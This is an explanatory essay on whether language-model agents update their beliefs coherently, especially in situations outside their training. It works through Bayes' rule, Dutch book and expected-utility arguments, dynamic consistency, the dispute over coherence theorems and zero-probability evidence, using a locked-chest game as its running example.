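# Do language-model agents update coherently in situations their training never covered?

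## Language-model agents, in-context learning and Bayes' rule

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and connects it to tools, so that the model's output can run commands, open web pages or edit files. Agents write software, browse websites and carry out parts of scientific research. As they work, they encounter facts they weren't given at the start, such as a function that no longer exists, a button that has moved or an experiment that fails. Bayes' rule is the standard rule in probability theory for revising expectations in light of new facts, and a good deal of theory suggests that a well-trained language model approximately follows it. It is much less clear how far this holds in situations absent from the training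 data.

### The loop and the history

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works. The program combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the output is an answer for the user, the turn ends. If it is a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder, the program runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn. The server stores nothing between requests, so each prompt must contain everything that came before, and the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one.

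The agent's *history* is everything in that growing prompt: the instructions, the observations from tools, and the agent's own earlier outputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also counts tool definitions and external data as part of an agent's context. The history includes the agent's outputs even when they have no effect on the world. In the agent that *CB-Agent* (2026) describes, a step can be a "Think" action, a passage of reasoning for which the environment returns only "OK". The passage stays in the history, and every later step depends on it.

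Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for any input, and in ordinary use they don't change while the agent works. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, write the model as a function $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_{<t}$ for the text so far, which grows during a task, and $x_t$ for the next token. The same history therefore always produces the same probabilities, even if the world has changed in the meantime. Something the agent has discovered can affect what it does next only if the history contains some trace of it.

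Agents do adapt, however. If a language model is shown three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word, it will usually continue in French. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, a change in a model's predictions or behaviour caused by the content of its context while its weights stay fixed. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, relate it to older statistical methods in which a model's parameters vary with the circumstances. On this view, one fixed network can behave like a large family of predictors, and the context determines which one it acts as. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as learning. Amayuelas and colleagues reserve "model-level adaptation" for systems whose predictive machinery itself improves, and they think today's agents mostly vary the inputs to machinery that stays the same. But they grant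 that observations made during an episode can make an agent's forecasts more accurate, so we can ask whether those forecasts change coherently without settling whether the agent is learning.

An agent may keep a file of notes ("the user prefers simple wording") or a library of procedures outside the context, but these usually affect the model only when the program copies them back into the prompt. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) therefore classes both as context-based adaptation rather than adaptation of the weights. There are exceptions. *OLIVIA* (2026) leaves the language model frozen but attaches a small decision layer to it, and feedback updates that layer while the agent is running. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) aims to train on an agent's past experience so that it no longer has to be in the prompt. Standard reinforcement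 learning also changes the weights between episodes. But in the middle of a task, an ordinary agent adapts only through the history.

The history can also shrink. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can involve. When a conversation approaches this limit, Codex *compacts* it by replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list. The model can no longer access anything the list leaves out unless a tool fetches it again.

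### Bayes' rule and a locked chest

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after some evidence $E$ in terms of probabilities that were available before:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of $H$ before the evidence. $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of seeing $E$ if $H$ is true, and $P(E)$ is the overall probability of $E$, summed over all the hypotheses being considered. $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior. To *conditionalise* is to adopt the posterior as one's new probability for $H$ after observing $E$.

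In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a text game in which an agent has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. In the normal world, the key works on 80% of tries, independently each time, and the hammer never works. In the changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed try returns "nothing" in both worlds, so one failure with the key could be bad luck or a sign that the lock has changed.

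Suppose the normal world has a prior probability of 0.9 and the changed world 0.1. These two numbers are pure invention, for illustration (the game's designers used 0.05 and 0.30 for the changed world). A failure is certain in the changed world and has probability 0.2 in the normal one, so after $k$ failures

$$P(\text{changed} \mid k \text{ failures}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^k}.$$

The odds in favour of the changed world start at 1 to 9. A failure is five times as likely in that world, so each failure multiplies the odds by five. They become 5 to 9 after one failure, 25 to 9 after two and 125 to 9 after three.

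| Failures of the key so far | Probability of the changed world | Chance that the key works next | Chance that the hammer works next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.720 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.514 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.212 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.054 | 0.933 |

The two right-hand columns are forecasts of what will happen next, and they come from averaging. After one failure the normal world has probability 0.643, and there the key works 80% of the time; in the changed world it never works; so the chance that the next try succeeds is 0.643 × 0.8, or 0.514. Statisticians call a forecast made in this way the *posterior predictive*. In general, write $z$ for the *latent task*, the unobserved rule or source that produced the data, and $h$ for the history. Then

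$$P(x_{\text{next}} \mid h) = \sum_z P(x_{\text{next}} \mid z, h)\,P(z \mid h).$$

In the chest game, $z$ has two values, normal and changed. *Bifrost* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model agents, with the agent's previous trajectories as evidence and a hidden "concept" in place of $z$.

In this game, the number of failures is the only thing about the tries that matters, so a compaction summary needs to preserve that count. The posterior can stay at 0.933 if the summary reads "the key failed three times". But if it reads "the chest is still locked", the count is lost, and the agent can't tell from the new history whether its posterior should be 0.357 or 0.933.

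An agent can update coherently and still be wrong. If it starts with a prior of 0.5 for the changed world and applies Bayes' rule without error, it reaches 0.833 after a single failure. That figure is far too high if only one chest in ten has really changed, even though the agent updated correctly. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) makes the same distinction and examines whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another over time, setting aside whether they match an external truth. Coherent updating also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on its beliefs. It could assign a probability of 0.735 to the changed world after two failures and still keep turning the key.

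### Conditionalising over strings

The claim that a language model updates by Bayes' rule is ambiguous, because the model's probabilities might be about at least three kinds of thing: strings of text, latent tasks, and propositions. For strings, the claim is true of every language model, regardless of its intelligence or training.

A language model assigns a probability to a whole string by multiplying its next-token probabilities together:

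$$p(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid x_1 \cdots x_{n-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability. To conditionalise on the first $m$ tokens, we divide the probability of the whole string by the probability of those tokens. The first $m$ factors cancel, leaving the product of the later next-token probabilities, which the network would output anyway after reading the first $m$ tokens. Any such network, even one with random weights, passes this test, because its outputs define the joint distribution against which they would be checked.

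Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, points out that a collection of next-token distributions does not always define a proper distribution over finite strings, because some of the probability can go to strings that never end. Conditional probabilities after a prefix of probability zero also have to be set by convention, because computing them would mean dividing by zero. For an agent, the guarantee holds only while each history extends the one before. Compaction replaces the history with a different string, so the cancellation no longer connects the forecasts made before and after it.

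A model can meet the guarantee and still update in the wrong direction. For example, a model that follows the gambler's fallacy might give the key a 0.72 chance of working before any tries, 0.80 after one failure and 0.90 after two. These forecasts rise when they should fall, but they still define a valid probability distribution over strings. The probability of two failures in a row is 0.28 × 0.20 = 0.056, and the probability of three is 0.28 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0056. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.10, which is the probability the model assigns to a third failure after two, so its forecasts obey Bayes' rule over strings.

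### Conditionalising over latent tasks

A model conditionalises over latent tasks if its forecasts equal the posterior predictive for some stated list of tasks with stated priors. For the chest, those forecasts would be the figures in the table. The backwards model's forecasts are far from these figures. After two failures it gives the key a probability of 0.90, while the two-world calculation gives 0.212.

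No choice of worlds or priors can justify the backwards model's updates, as long as each world has its own fixed chance of failure and the tries within it are independent. Let $q$ be the chance of failure in a given world. The probability that the first try fails is the average of $q$ over the worlds, $E[q]$, and the probability that the first two both fail is $E[q^2]$. The probability of a second failure, given a first, is therefore $E[q^2]/E[q]$. Since $E[q^2]$ is never smaller than $E[q]^2$, this ratio is never smaller than $E[q]$. So after one failure, another is at least as likely as before, whereas in the backwards model it becomes less likely.

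A model that stays at 0.72 forever also misses every row of the table but the first, yet this is exactly what Bayes' rule would produce for someone certain from the start that there is only one world and that the key works there 72% of the time. Whether the model counts as Bayesian therefore depends on the list of tasks, which has to be fixed in advance. Anyone free to choose the tasks afterwards can make any model pass by treating each complete string as a separate task and using the model's probability for that string as that task's prior. Cotterell makes a similar complaint about surprisal theory, the view that a word is harder to read the less probable it is under some language model. Some language model will always fit the reading data unless something other than those data determines which model to use.

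When researchers generate the training corpus themselves, they know the list. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player who switched from key to hammer with a probability equal to the Bayesian posterior. With a prior of 5% for the changed world, the posterior is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The trained networks gave the hammer probabilities of 22% and 56%, a close match in situations their training covered. This does not show that the networks represent two worlds internally, because they could have copied the right frequencies from the corpus. But the definition does not require an internal representation, and a lookup table with the right entries would satisfy it.

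In the same experiment, most of the games in some corpora came from a different player, who kept turning the key until it had failed four times. At one setting, players in the corpus chose the hammer in only about 1 in 23 decisions after two failures, though the probability that the lock had changed was still 57%. Networks trained on those games chose the hammer about as rarely. This is correct as a prediction of the next move, because the latent task includes the player as well as the lock, and a network trained mostly on players who are slow to switch will be slow to switch too. Testing what a network predicts about the lock would require looking at the probabilities it gives to the game's reply after a move.

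Ordinary training text is full of hidden sources like that player. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia in which contributors disagree with one another and one unnamed contributor writes each article. A model trained on such a collection learned to produce articles that were each internally consistent, though the collection as a whole was not. Each article's opening narrows down who is writing, and the continuation follows from that. But nobody can list all the sources and their priors for a model trained on a large part of the internet, so conditionalisation over latent tasks is much harder to test there than in a game.

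### Conditionalising over propositions

People usually want to know how probable an agent considers some statement about the world, for instance that the lock has changed. Such a statement expresses a proposition, which can be worded in many ways. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) derives that a probability over propositions must give logically equivalent sentences the same value. The values for a statement and its denial must also sum to one. Conditionalising adds a requirement across time. Before the first try, the agent can be asked how probable it is that the lock has changed, supposing that the key fails once. If the key then fails once, the probability the agent gives that the lock has changed should match its earlier answer.

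Coherence over strings doesn't guarantee any of this. Suppose that after two failures the backwards model is asked whether the lock has changed, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.70. Asked at the same point whether the lock is the same as ever, it gives "yes" 0.60. The two probabilities add up to 1.30 instead of 1, but this doesn't violate the chain rule, because the questions are different strings and the rule doesn't relate the probabilities of tokens that follow one to those that follow the other. So on the same three tries at a chest, a single model's probabilities can be coherent over strings, wrong over latent tasks and incoherent over propositions.

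Measuring how strongly a model believes a proposition requires an assumption. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out that output probabilities belong to tokens, so some further principle has to link them to degrees of belief. In practice, "yes", "no" and their synonyms do not receive all of the probability, since some of it goes to irrelevant tokens. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose a principle that computes strength of belief from next-token probabilities, but they doubt that it applies to every model. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, while the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict the text badly. On their account, training that rewards truthfulness can turn such states into beliefs. Researchers can test whether the probabilities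 of "yes" and "no" are coherent without settling whether a model has beliefs, but the answer affects whether an inconsistency amounts to irrationality or is only a fact about text prediction.

Getting the latent tasks right does not guarantee coherence over propositions either. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof, which also applies to the chest. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who maintains that the lock has changed and half from an author who denies it. The first writes in a formal style 70% of the time, and the second 30%. A formal question therefore makes the first author 70% likely, so a perfect predictor of this text assigns probability 0.70 to the statement that the lock has changed. When the same question is in a casual style, it assigns 0.30. Someone betting against the model at those prices could sell it the claim at 0.70,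 buy it back at 0.30, and gain 0.40 whether or not the lock has changed.

One obvious reply is that the model has done nothing wrong, because style really is evidence about the author in that corpus. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but argues that once the model is in use, the asker freely chooses the style of a question, that this style has no bearing on the lock, and that nothing in the training loss reflects the difference. That seems right for wordings that carry no information, but the wording of real questions often does carry some. For example, a person who asks why the lock is broken may have looked at it.

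### From trained histories to new ones

A language model automatically conditionalises over strings, whether the history is familiar or strange. It must learn in training to conditionalise over latent tasks and propositions, and there is an argument, from the form of the training loss, that a good enough predictor will approximate the posterior predictive on histories like those it was trained on. But after an hour of tool calls, an agent's history matches no training document, and the agent may also meet stranger things, such as a chest that swings open by itself, which cannot happen in either of the two worlds. What the model does then affects, among other things, whether the agent can be dynamically consistent, that is, whether it will carry out at each later point the plan that it judged best at the start. If a model conditionalises over latent tasks and propositions on histories that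 its training covered, does it also do so on histories that its training did not cover?

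## Why consistency over time calls for conditionalising

An agent that doesn't conditionalise can abandon a plan that it judged best at the start, even when nothing happens that the plan didn't allow for. Suppose an agent has three tries at the chest and cares only about getting it open. The plan "key, key, hammer" always works in the changed world. In the normal world it fails only if the key fails twice, so it works 96% of the time. With priors of 0.1 and 0.9 for the two worlds, its overall chance of success is 0.964. Turning the key three times succeeds with probability 0.893, because it never works in the changed world. One try of the key and two of the hammer succeed with probability 0.820. (Other orders of two keys and one hammer also reach 0.964, but trying the key twice first opens the chest sooner on average.)

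After the key has failed twice, an agent that conditionalises gives the changed world a probability of 0.735. The hammer then has a 0.735 chance of working and the key 0.212, so the agent picks up the hammer, as planned. Another agent starts with the same prior and plan, but after two failures it gives the changed world a probability of only 0.2. It therefore thinks the key has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of working and the hammer only 0.2, so it turns the key again. Its goal hasn't changed and nobody has misled it, but it has abandoned the plan it chose, worth 0.964, for one worth 0.893.

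This is a failure of dynamic consistency. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) defines the property for an agent that decides at several points in time. The course of action the agent considers best at a later point must also be best when judged from every earlier point. The converse must hold too, provided the later point had a positive probability of being reached. Switching tools after two failures is therefore consistent, because the plan already contained that switch. A rule that assigns an action to every possible history is a *policy*. The *ex ante optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected value judged before any observation.

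### The diachronic Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, the agent takes some of the bets before seeing the evidence and some after. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis (2010) recalls writing the diachronic Dutch book argument for conditionalising as a course handout in 1972, because he thought it was well known but could not find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973, with full credit to Lewis.

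The agent that drops to 0.2 is open to such a scheme. Before the first try, its prior gives a probability of 0.136 to the key failing twice (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1). Supposing that the key does fail twice, its prior gives the changed world 0.735. Following the recipe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker sells the agent three tickets, each at a price that its prior makes fair:

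| What the ticket pays | Price |
|---|---|
| $100 if the key fails twice and the lock has changed | $10.00 |
| $73.53 if the key does not fail twice | $63.53 |
| $53.53 if the key fails twice | $7.28 |

The agent has paid $80.81. If the key works within two tries, the agent collects $73.53 and has lost $7.28. If the key fails twice, it collects $53.53. Since it now gives the changed world a probability of only 0.2, it will also sell the $100 ticket back for $20, which brings the total to $73.53 and the loss to $7.28 again. An agent that conditionalised would want $73.53 for the $100 ticket, and the scheme would fail. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that following the rule protects an agent from such schemes.

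The argument needs five premises:

1. The agent treats its probabilities as fair prices, and will take several bets together if it would take each of them alone.
2. It knows in advance what it might learn. The possibilities form a *partition*, a list of which exactly one item will turn out true. Here the list is "the key fails twice" and "it does not".
3. Its prior gives the evidence a positive probability.
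4. It has a definite rule for updating before the evidence arrives, and the bookmaker knows the rule.
5. An agent that approves a guaranteed loss, by its own valuations, has something wrong with it.

Bas van Fraassen objected that the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, since a bookmaker has no strategy against someone whose probabilities change in an unforeseen way. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) agrees. A person may reasonably decide that their old prior was biased, so the essay applies the requirement to plans for updating, not to changes of mind. People often have no such plan, but a language model comes close to having one. Its fixed weights determine in advance its probabilities for every possible history, and anyone with a copy can run it beforehand to find out what price it will accept.

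A model might have a disposition to update but no opinion about how likely the evidence was. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* covers this case too, where the requirement is weaker. It must be possible to add probabilities for the evidence to the agent's earlier beliefs so that its later beliefs come from conditionalising. Suppose the agent gives the changed world 0.1 now, will give it 0.2 after two failures and will give it 0 otherwise. This agent meets the requirement, because its later beliefs would come from conditionalising if it gave two failures a probability of one half. An agent that would raise its probability whatever happened could not meet it. So the agent that drops to 0.2 is incoherent only because it also had a view about how often keys fail.

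The fifth premise is open to doubt, because an agent can refuse to bet, and someone might even reward it for having an odd rule. The Dutch book is better read as a sign that the agent's valuations conflict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches roughly this conclusion. At the start, the agent values the $100 ticket at $73.53, supposing that the key fails twice, but it follows a rule that will make it sell the ticket for $20 if that happens.

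*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* raises a broader doubt, because the same kind of argument supports the Reflection Principle, which seems false. This principle requires that, supposing you will later give a claim probability $r$, you give it probability $r$ now. Christensen imagined someone who has taken a drug that will make him believe he can fly. He should not treat that future belief as evidence that he can fly. In Talbott's example, a woman knows that she had spaghetti last night, but in a year she will have forgotten and will give a probability of about 0.1 to having had spaghetti that night. She shouldn't be less confident today because she will later forget.

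A language-model agent whose history is about to be compacted is in much the same position as Talbott's diner. If the summary will omit the count of failures, the agent can foresee that its later probability will rest on less evidence, so it would be a mistake to adopt that probability now. The argument for conditionalising is most convincing when the agent keeps its evidence and nothing impairs its judgement in the meantime.

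### The expected-utility argument

Peter Brown gave an argument in 1976 that has no bookmaker in it. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, sets it out as a choice among updating rules. Like the Dutch book, it assumes a known partition of possible evidence, $E_1, \dots, E_n$. It also assumes:

1. For each possible piece of evidence there is a known set of actions that will then be open.
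2. The utility of an action depends only on the action and on how the world is, and this utility function stays the same throughout.
3. After updating, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its new probabilities.
4. The value of an updating rule is the expected utility, judged by the prior, of the actions to which it leads.

Write $a_R(E_i)$ for the action that an agent with updating rule $R$ takes after learning $E_i$, and $w$ for a possible state of the world. The value of the rule is then

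$$V(R) = \sum_i P(E_i) \sum_{w \in E_i} P(w \mid E_i)\, U(a_R(E_i), w).$$

Each inner sum involves only one piece of evidence and the action taken after it. A conditionaliser, by definition, takes the action that maximises this sum. No other rule can do better in any inner sum, so none can do better in total.

By the third try at the chest, the key has already worked with probability 0.864. Taking the hammer in the remaining cases adds 0.136 × 0.735, for a total of 0.964. Taking the key adds 0.136 × 0.212, for a total of 0.893. If some $E_i$ has a prior probability of zero, its term is zero whatever the agent does, so the argument doesn't constrain how the agent should respond to it.

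Brown's argument shows that no rule beats conditionalising, but other rules can tie with it. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) points out that the inequality is strict only where the conditionaliser's action is uniquely best. After two failures, the hammer is the better choice for any agent that gives the changed world a probability above 0.444 (where $p = 0.8(1-p)$). Agents at 0.5 and 0.99 both pick it up and open as many chests as the agent at 0.735. Their choices would differ only in other decisions, such as bets at various odds.

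Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, close this gap by scoring the beliefs themselves, using a measure of how good it is to have certain probabilities given how the world actually is. The measure must be *proper*, which means that an agent expects its own probabilities to score better than any others. Conditionalising then has a higher expected score than any other rule. Squared error, where lower is better, is a proper measure. After two failures, conditionalising gives the changed world a probability of 0.735, which has an expected squared error of 0.195, compared with 0.250 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.481 for 0.2. The logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models is also proper.

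All of these expectations use the agent's own prior, so neither argument promises good results to an agent whose prior is badly wrong.

### Why this bears on trained agents

Nobody training an agent with reinforcement learning has to tell it to obey Bayes' rule. In its basic form, the procedure draws tasks from some collection, lets the agent attempt them, and adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. With $z$ for the latent task, the quantity it tries to raise is

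$$J(\pi) = \sum_z P_{\text{train}}(z)\, E[\text{reward} \mid z, \pi],$$

where $\pi$ is the whole policy. This is an ex ante score. It plays the part that the prior expectation plays in Brown's argument, with the frequencies of tasks in training in place of the agent's prior. If nine training chests in ten are normal, "key, key, hammer" opens 96.4% of them and no other policy opens more. An ideally trained agent that also has a small reason to finish early will therefore reach for the hammer after two failures, just as if it had calculated 0.735.

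The "as if" matters because reinforcement learning on choices shapes beliefs only to the extent that they change the choices. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.735 earns the same reward for opening chests as one that assigns 0.5, if both make the same choices. "Ideally trained" is also a strong condition. A network trained only to imitate players who are slow to switch would keep turning the key, which is optimal for predicting those players but not for opening chests.

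It also matters that the training score is an average. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) compare averaging with other standards for choosing a rule in advance. Their subject is econometrics, where a regulator might publish a rule for approving drugs and then want to depart from it once the trial results are in. They show that a rule that maximises an average under a single prior is dynamically consistent, while a *minimax* rule, which makes the worst case as good as possible, need not be.

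Suppose a developer trained the chest agent to maximise the lower of its success rates in the two worlds. The best policy would then be to turn the key twice and, if both tries failed, use the hammer about 96% of the time and the key about 4%. Using the key occasionally at that point slightly raises success in the normal world and lowers it in the changed world, until both rates are 0.961. Lim and Park prove that such rules are always optimal for some prior, which here gives the changed world a probability of about 3%. But an agent that started at 10% would give the changed world a probability of 0.735 after two failures. By its own probabilities, the hammer would then be the better choice, even in the 4% of cases where the policy has it turn the key.

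### When keeping to the plan means ignoring the update

Conditionalising guarantees dynamic consistency only if the agent maximises expected utility and its preferences stay fixed. The preferences of Hammond's potential addict change. He would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, and he would rather never start than become an addict, but once he has started, he will prefer to continue. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* uses this example to compare three ways of choosing. A *myopic* agent starts, planning to stop, and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the change and never starts. A *resolute* agent, in the theory Edward McClennen developed in 1990, starts and then stops as planned, even though it then prefers to continue. Better updating wouldn't help the addict, because he learns nothing unexpected about the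 world.

An agent can also update every one of its priors by Bayes' rule and still be inconsistent. In an example from Siniscalchi, an urn holds 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. A cautious agent judges each bet by its lowest possible probability of winning. It wins if the ball drawn is green, and otherwise it must bet on amber or blue. Beforehand it prefers blue, because "blue or green" is certain to cover 60 balls, while "amber or green" might cover only 30. When it learns that the ball is not green, it switches to amber, whereas a resolute agent would stay with blue. It switches because at least a third of the remaining balls are amber, while there might be no blue balls at all.

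These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, that a choice between two options should not depend on what happens in cases where both give the same result. Under some further assumptions, this principle is equivalent to dynamic consistency together with Bayesian updating. So the link between consistency and conditionalising depends on expected-utility preferences as well as probabilities.

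In *counterfactual mugging*, the best plan before a coin toss differs from the best choice after updating on the result, even for an agent with fixed, ordinary preferences. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. After tails, the agent is certain that the coin landed tails, so paying only costs it $100.

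Brown's formula doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, because it requires that what the agent receives in a given world depend only on the action it takes in that world. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's winnings after heads depend on what it would do after tails, so one can't choose the best action for each observation separately. Under Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, the agent follows the policy that is best by its prior, so it pays after tails. It can give tails a probability of 1 and still pay, because it doesn't use that probability to choose.

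Threats have a similar structure. If Bob can tell what sort of person Alice is, she may benefit from being someone who would punish theft even at great harm to herself, because he will then probably never steal. But once he has stolen, carrying out the threat only makes her worse off.

For a trained model, a person could play the predictor by running a copy on the tails history before deciding what to pay after heads. If training included many such cases and scored them jointly, the average reward would favour paying after tails. An ideally trained agent would then look inconsistent to anyone who judged each action by its updated expected value. In ordinary tasks, where the result of a file edit doesn't depend on what the agent would have done with a different file, the ex ante optimal policy and step-by-step conditionalising lead to the same actions.

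### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some AI safety researchers make a more general claim, that sufficiently advanced agents will be coherent whatever the details of their training. They argue that an agent which does not act as an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes pursue a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They also claim that advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies, and conclude that these agents will maximise expected utility.

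Critics object that the theorems usually cited do not establish the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from four axioms about preferences and does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominance, but it assumes that preferences are transitive and *complete*. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, in which case the smallest improvement to one would make the agent prefer it.

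An agent might lack complete preferences. Suppose a programming agent can't rank a fast program against a readable one, and making the fast one slightly slower does not settle the question. It might swap the fast program for the readable one, then swap that for the slightly slower version of the first. It now has something worse, by its own standards, than what it started with. But it can avoid this without completing its preferences, if it never accepts anything worse than an option that it has already turned down. (A language-model agent could follow that policy only while its history still recorded what it had turned down.)

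Defenders reply that every theorem has assumptions, and that an English summary can leave some of them out without being wrong. They can also prove simple results of the disputed kind. For example, if an agent names a price for every swap, and no cycle of swaps extracts money from it, then its preferences cannot form a cycle. This result assumes completeness by requiring the agent to name a price for every swap. The two sides agree about most of the mathematics, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what earlier writers meant. The critics seem right that avoiding dominated strategies does not by itself make an agent an expected-utility maximiser.

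Another result on the defenders' side shows that coherence can rule out some behaviour without any appeal to a bookmaker. It concerns an agent that moves between states in a world without chance and cares only about where it ends up. Suppose the agent could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. If it starts in A, it ends in A when it could have had B, and the reverse if it starts in B. Staying put is therefore optimal only if all states are equally good, so it can't be the best policy for an agent that cares where it ends up. But if the steps along the way can also carry rewards, any behaviour is optimal for some choice of rewards. The proof also involves no uncertainty, so it has no bearing on how an agent should update.

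*One path to coherence* applies the idea to an ideal predictor, whose outputs narrow as its input supplies more conditions. It argues that such a system has a utility function over its outputs, given its inputs. The essay calls the route to this kind of coherence "conditionalization", by which it means making preferences conditional on the input, not applying Bayes' rule. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could become coherent in this sense by treating each preference as the right response to a particular input.

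That standard is so easy to meet that even the backwards model of the chest, which grows more confident in the key each time it fails, could meet it with a utility function that favours exactly those forecasts. *One path to coherence* notes that having a utility function does not guarantee self-consistent outputs, and it does not claim that training naturally produces the ideal predictor.

The case for expecting an agent at the chest to conditionalise doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Training supplies a definite reward and a definite distribution of tasks, so Brown's argument applies to any history that has positive probability under them. The argument needs both, even if the agent is advanced.

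## Novel states and evidence of probability zero

Brown's argument covers only histories with positive probability, so it matters whether an unfamiliar history has probability zero or is merely new. Almost every long history is new. If each tool call could return just ten equally likely results, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> possible histories after twenty calls, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Most new histories are harmless. An agent may never have seen this chest in this room, but if the key has failed twice, its forecast should depend only on the two failures.

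A *novel state* is a history that did not appear in training. It may still be in the *training support*, the set of histories (or latent tasks) that have positive probability under the training distribution.

### Four kinds of novelty

A history with positive probability can be missing from the training data by chance. Suppose the key fails nine times and then works. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1 for the normal and changed worlds, this history has a probability of about 0.00000037 (0.9 × 0.2<sup>9</sup> × 0.8), so a million training games would probably not include it, even if the players kept trying the key after every failure. Bayes' rule still gives a definite answer. After nine failures the changed world has a probability above 0.99999, but the key never works there, so one success reduces that probability to zero.

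An agent can also have a prior of zero for the world it is in. Suppose the lock is only stiff, so that the key works on 10% of tries and the hammer never does, and the chest locks itself again after each success. An agent that considers only the normal and changed worlds will be certain of the normal one after the first success. From then on it gives the key a 0.8 chance on every try, even if it sees only five successes in fifty tries. The updating is well defined throughout, because any such record is possible in the normal world. But the stiff lock has a prior of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Catonini and Lanzani (2026), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, prove that a bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from an agent merely because it is wrong about how likely each observation is in each world, provided it applies Bayes' rule wherever it can. So this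 agent is coherent, even though it will always be wrong about the lock.

Then there is the chest that swings open by itself. This can't happen in either world, so Bayes' rule gives the changed world a new probability of

$$\frac{0 \times 0.1}{0 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.9} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

A *null event* is an event to which the prior gives probability zero. Halpern (2018) points out in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* that the standard way of updating leaves it unclear how an agent should proceed after learning that one has occurred.

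Finally, the agent may be unable to represent what is going on. Suppose the chest opens to a spoken password, but the agent's model has no variable for speech and no action of speaking. The model can't represent a password lock, so the agent has assigned it no probability at all, not even zero. When the key and the hammer both fail, the agent concludes that the world is normal and that it has been unlucky with the key. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a farming agent whose barley comes up deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus is to blame and that fungicide would have prevented it. The agent had no concept of either, and it probably wouldn't have discovered them by planting more barley.

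The same event can have probability zero for one agent and only a low probability for another. If an agent assigns a prior of 0.001 to a world where chests have faulty latches, a chest that swings open is improbable, but Bayes' rule still applies.

### A tiny prior and a zero prior

Suppose the changed world has a prior of one in a million. Each failure of the key still multiplies the odds of that world by five, so after $k$ failures the odds are $5^k$ to 999,999.

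| Failures of the key | Probability of the changed world, prior of one in a million | Probability of the changed world, prior of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.281 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.661 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.907 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.996 | 0 |

Nine failures make the changed world the more probable one, and an agent that had one try left would now use the hammer. The number of failures needed grows only with the logarithm of the odds against the changed world, so even a prior of one in a trillion needs just eighteen. An agent with a prior of zero would still give the key a 0.8 chance after a thousand failures. (If both agents have only three tries, though, they will behave in exactly the same way.)

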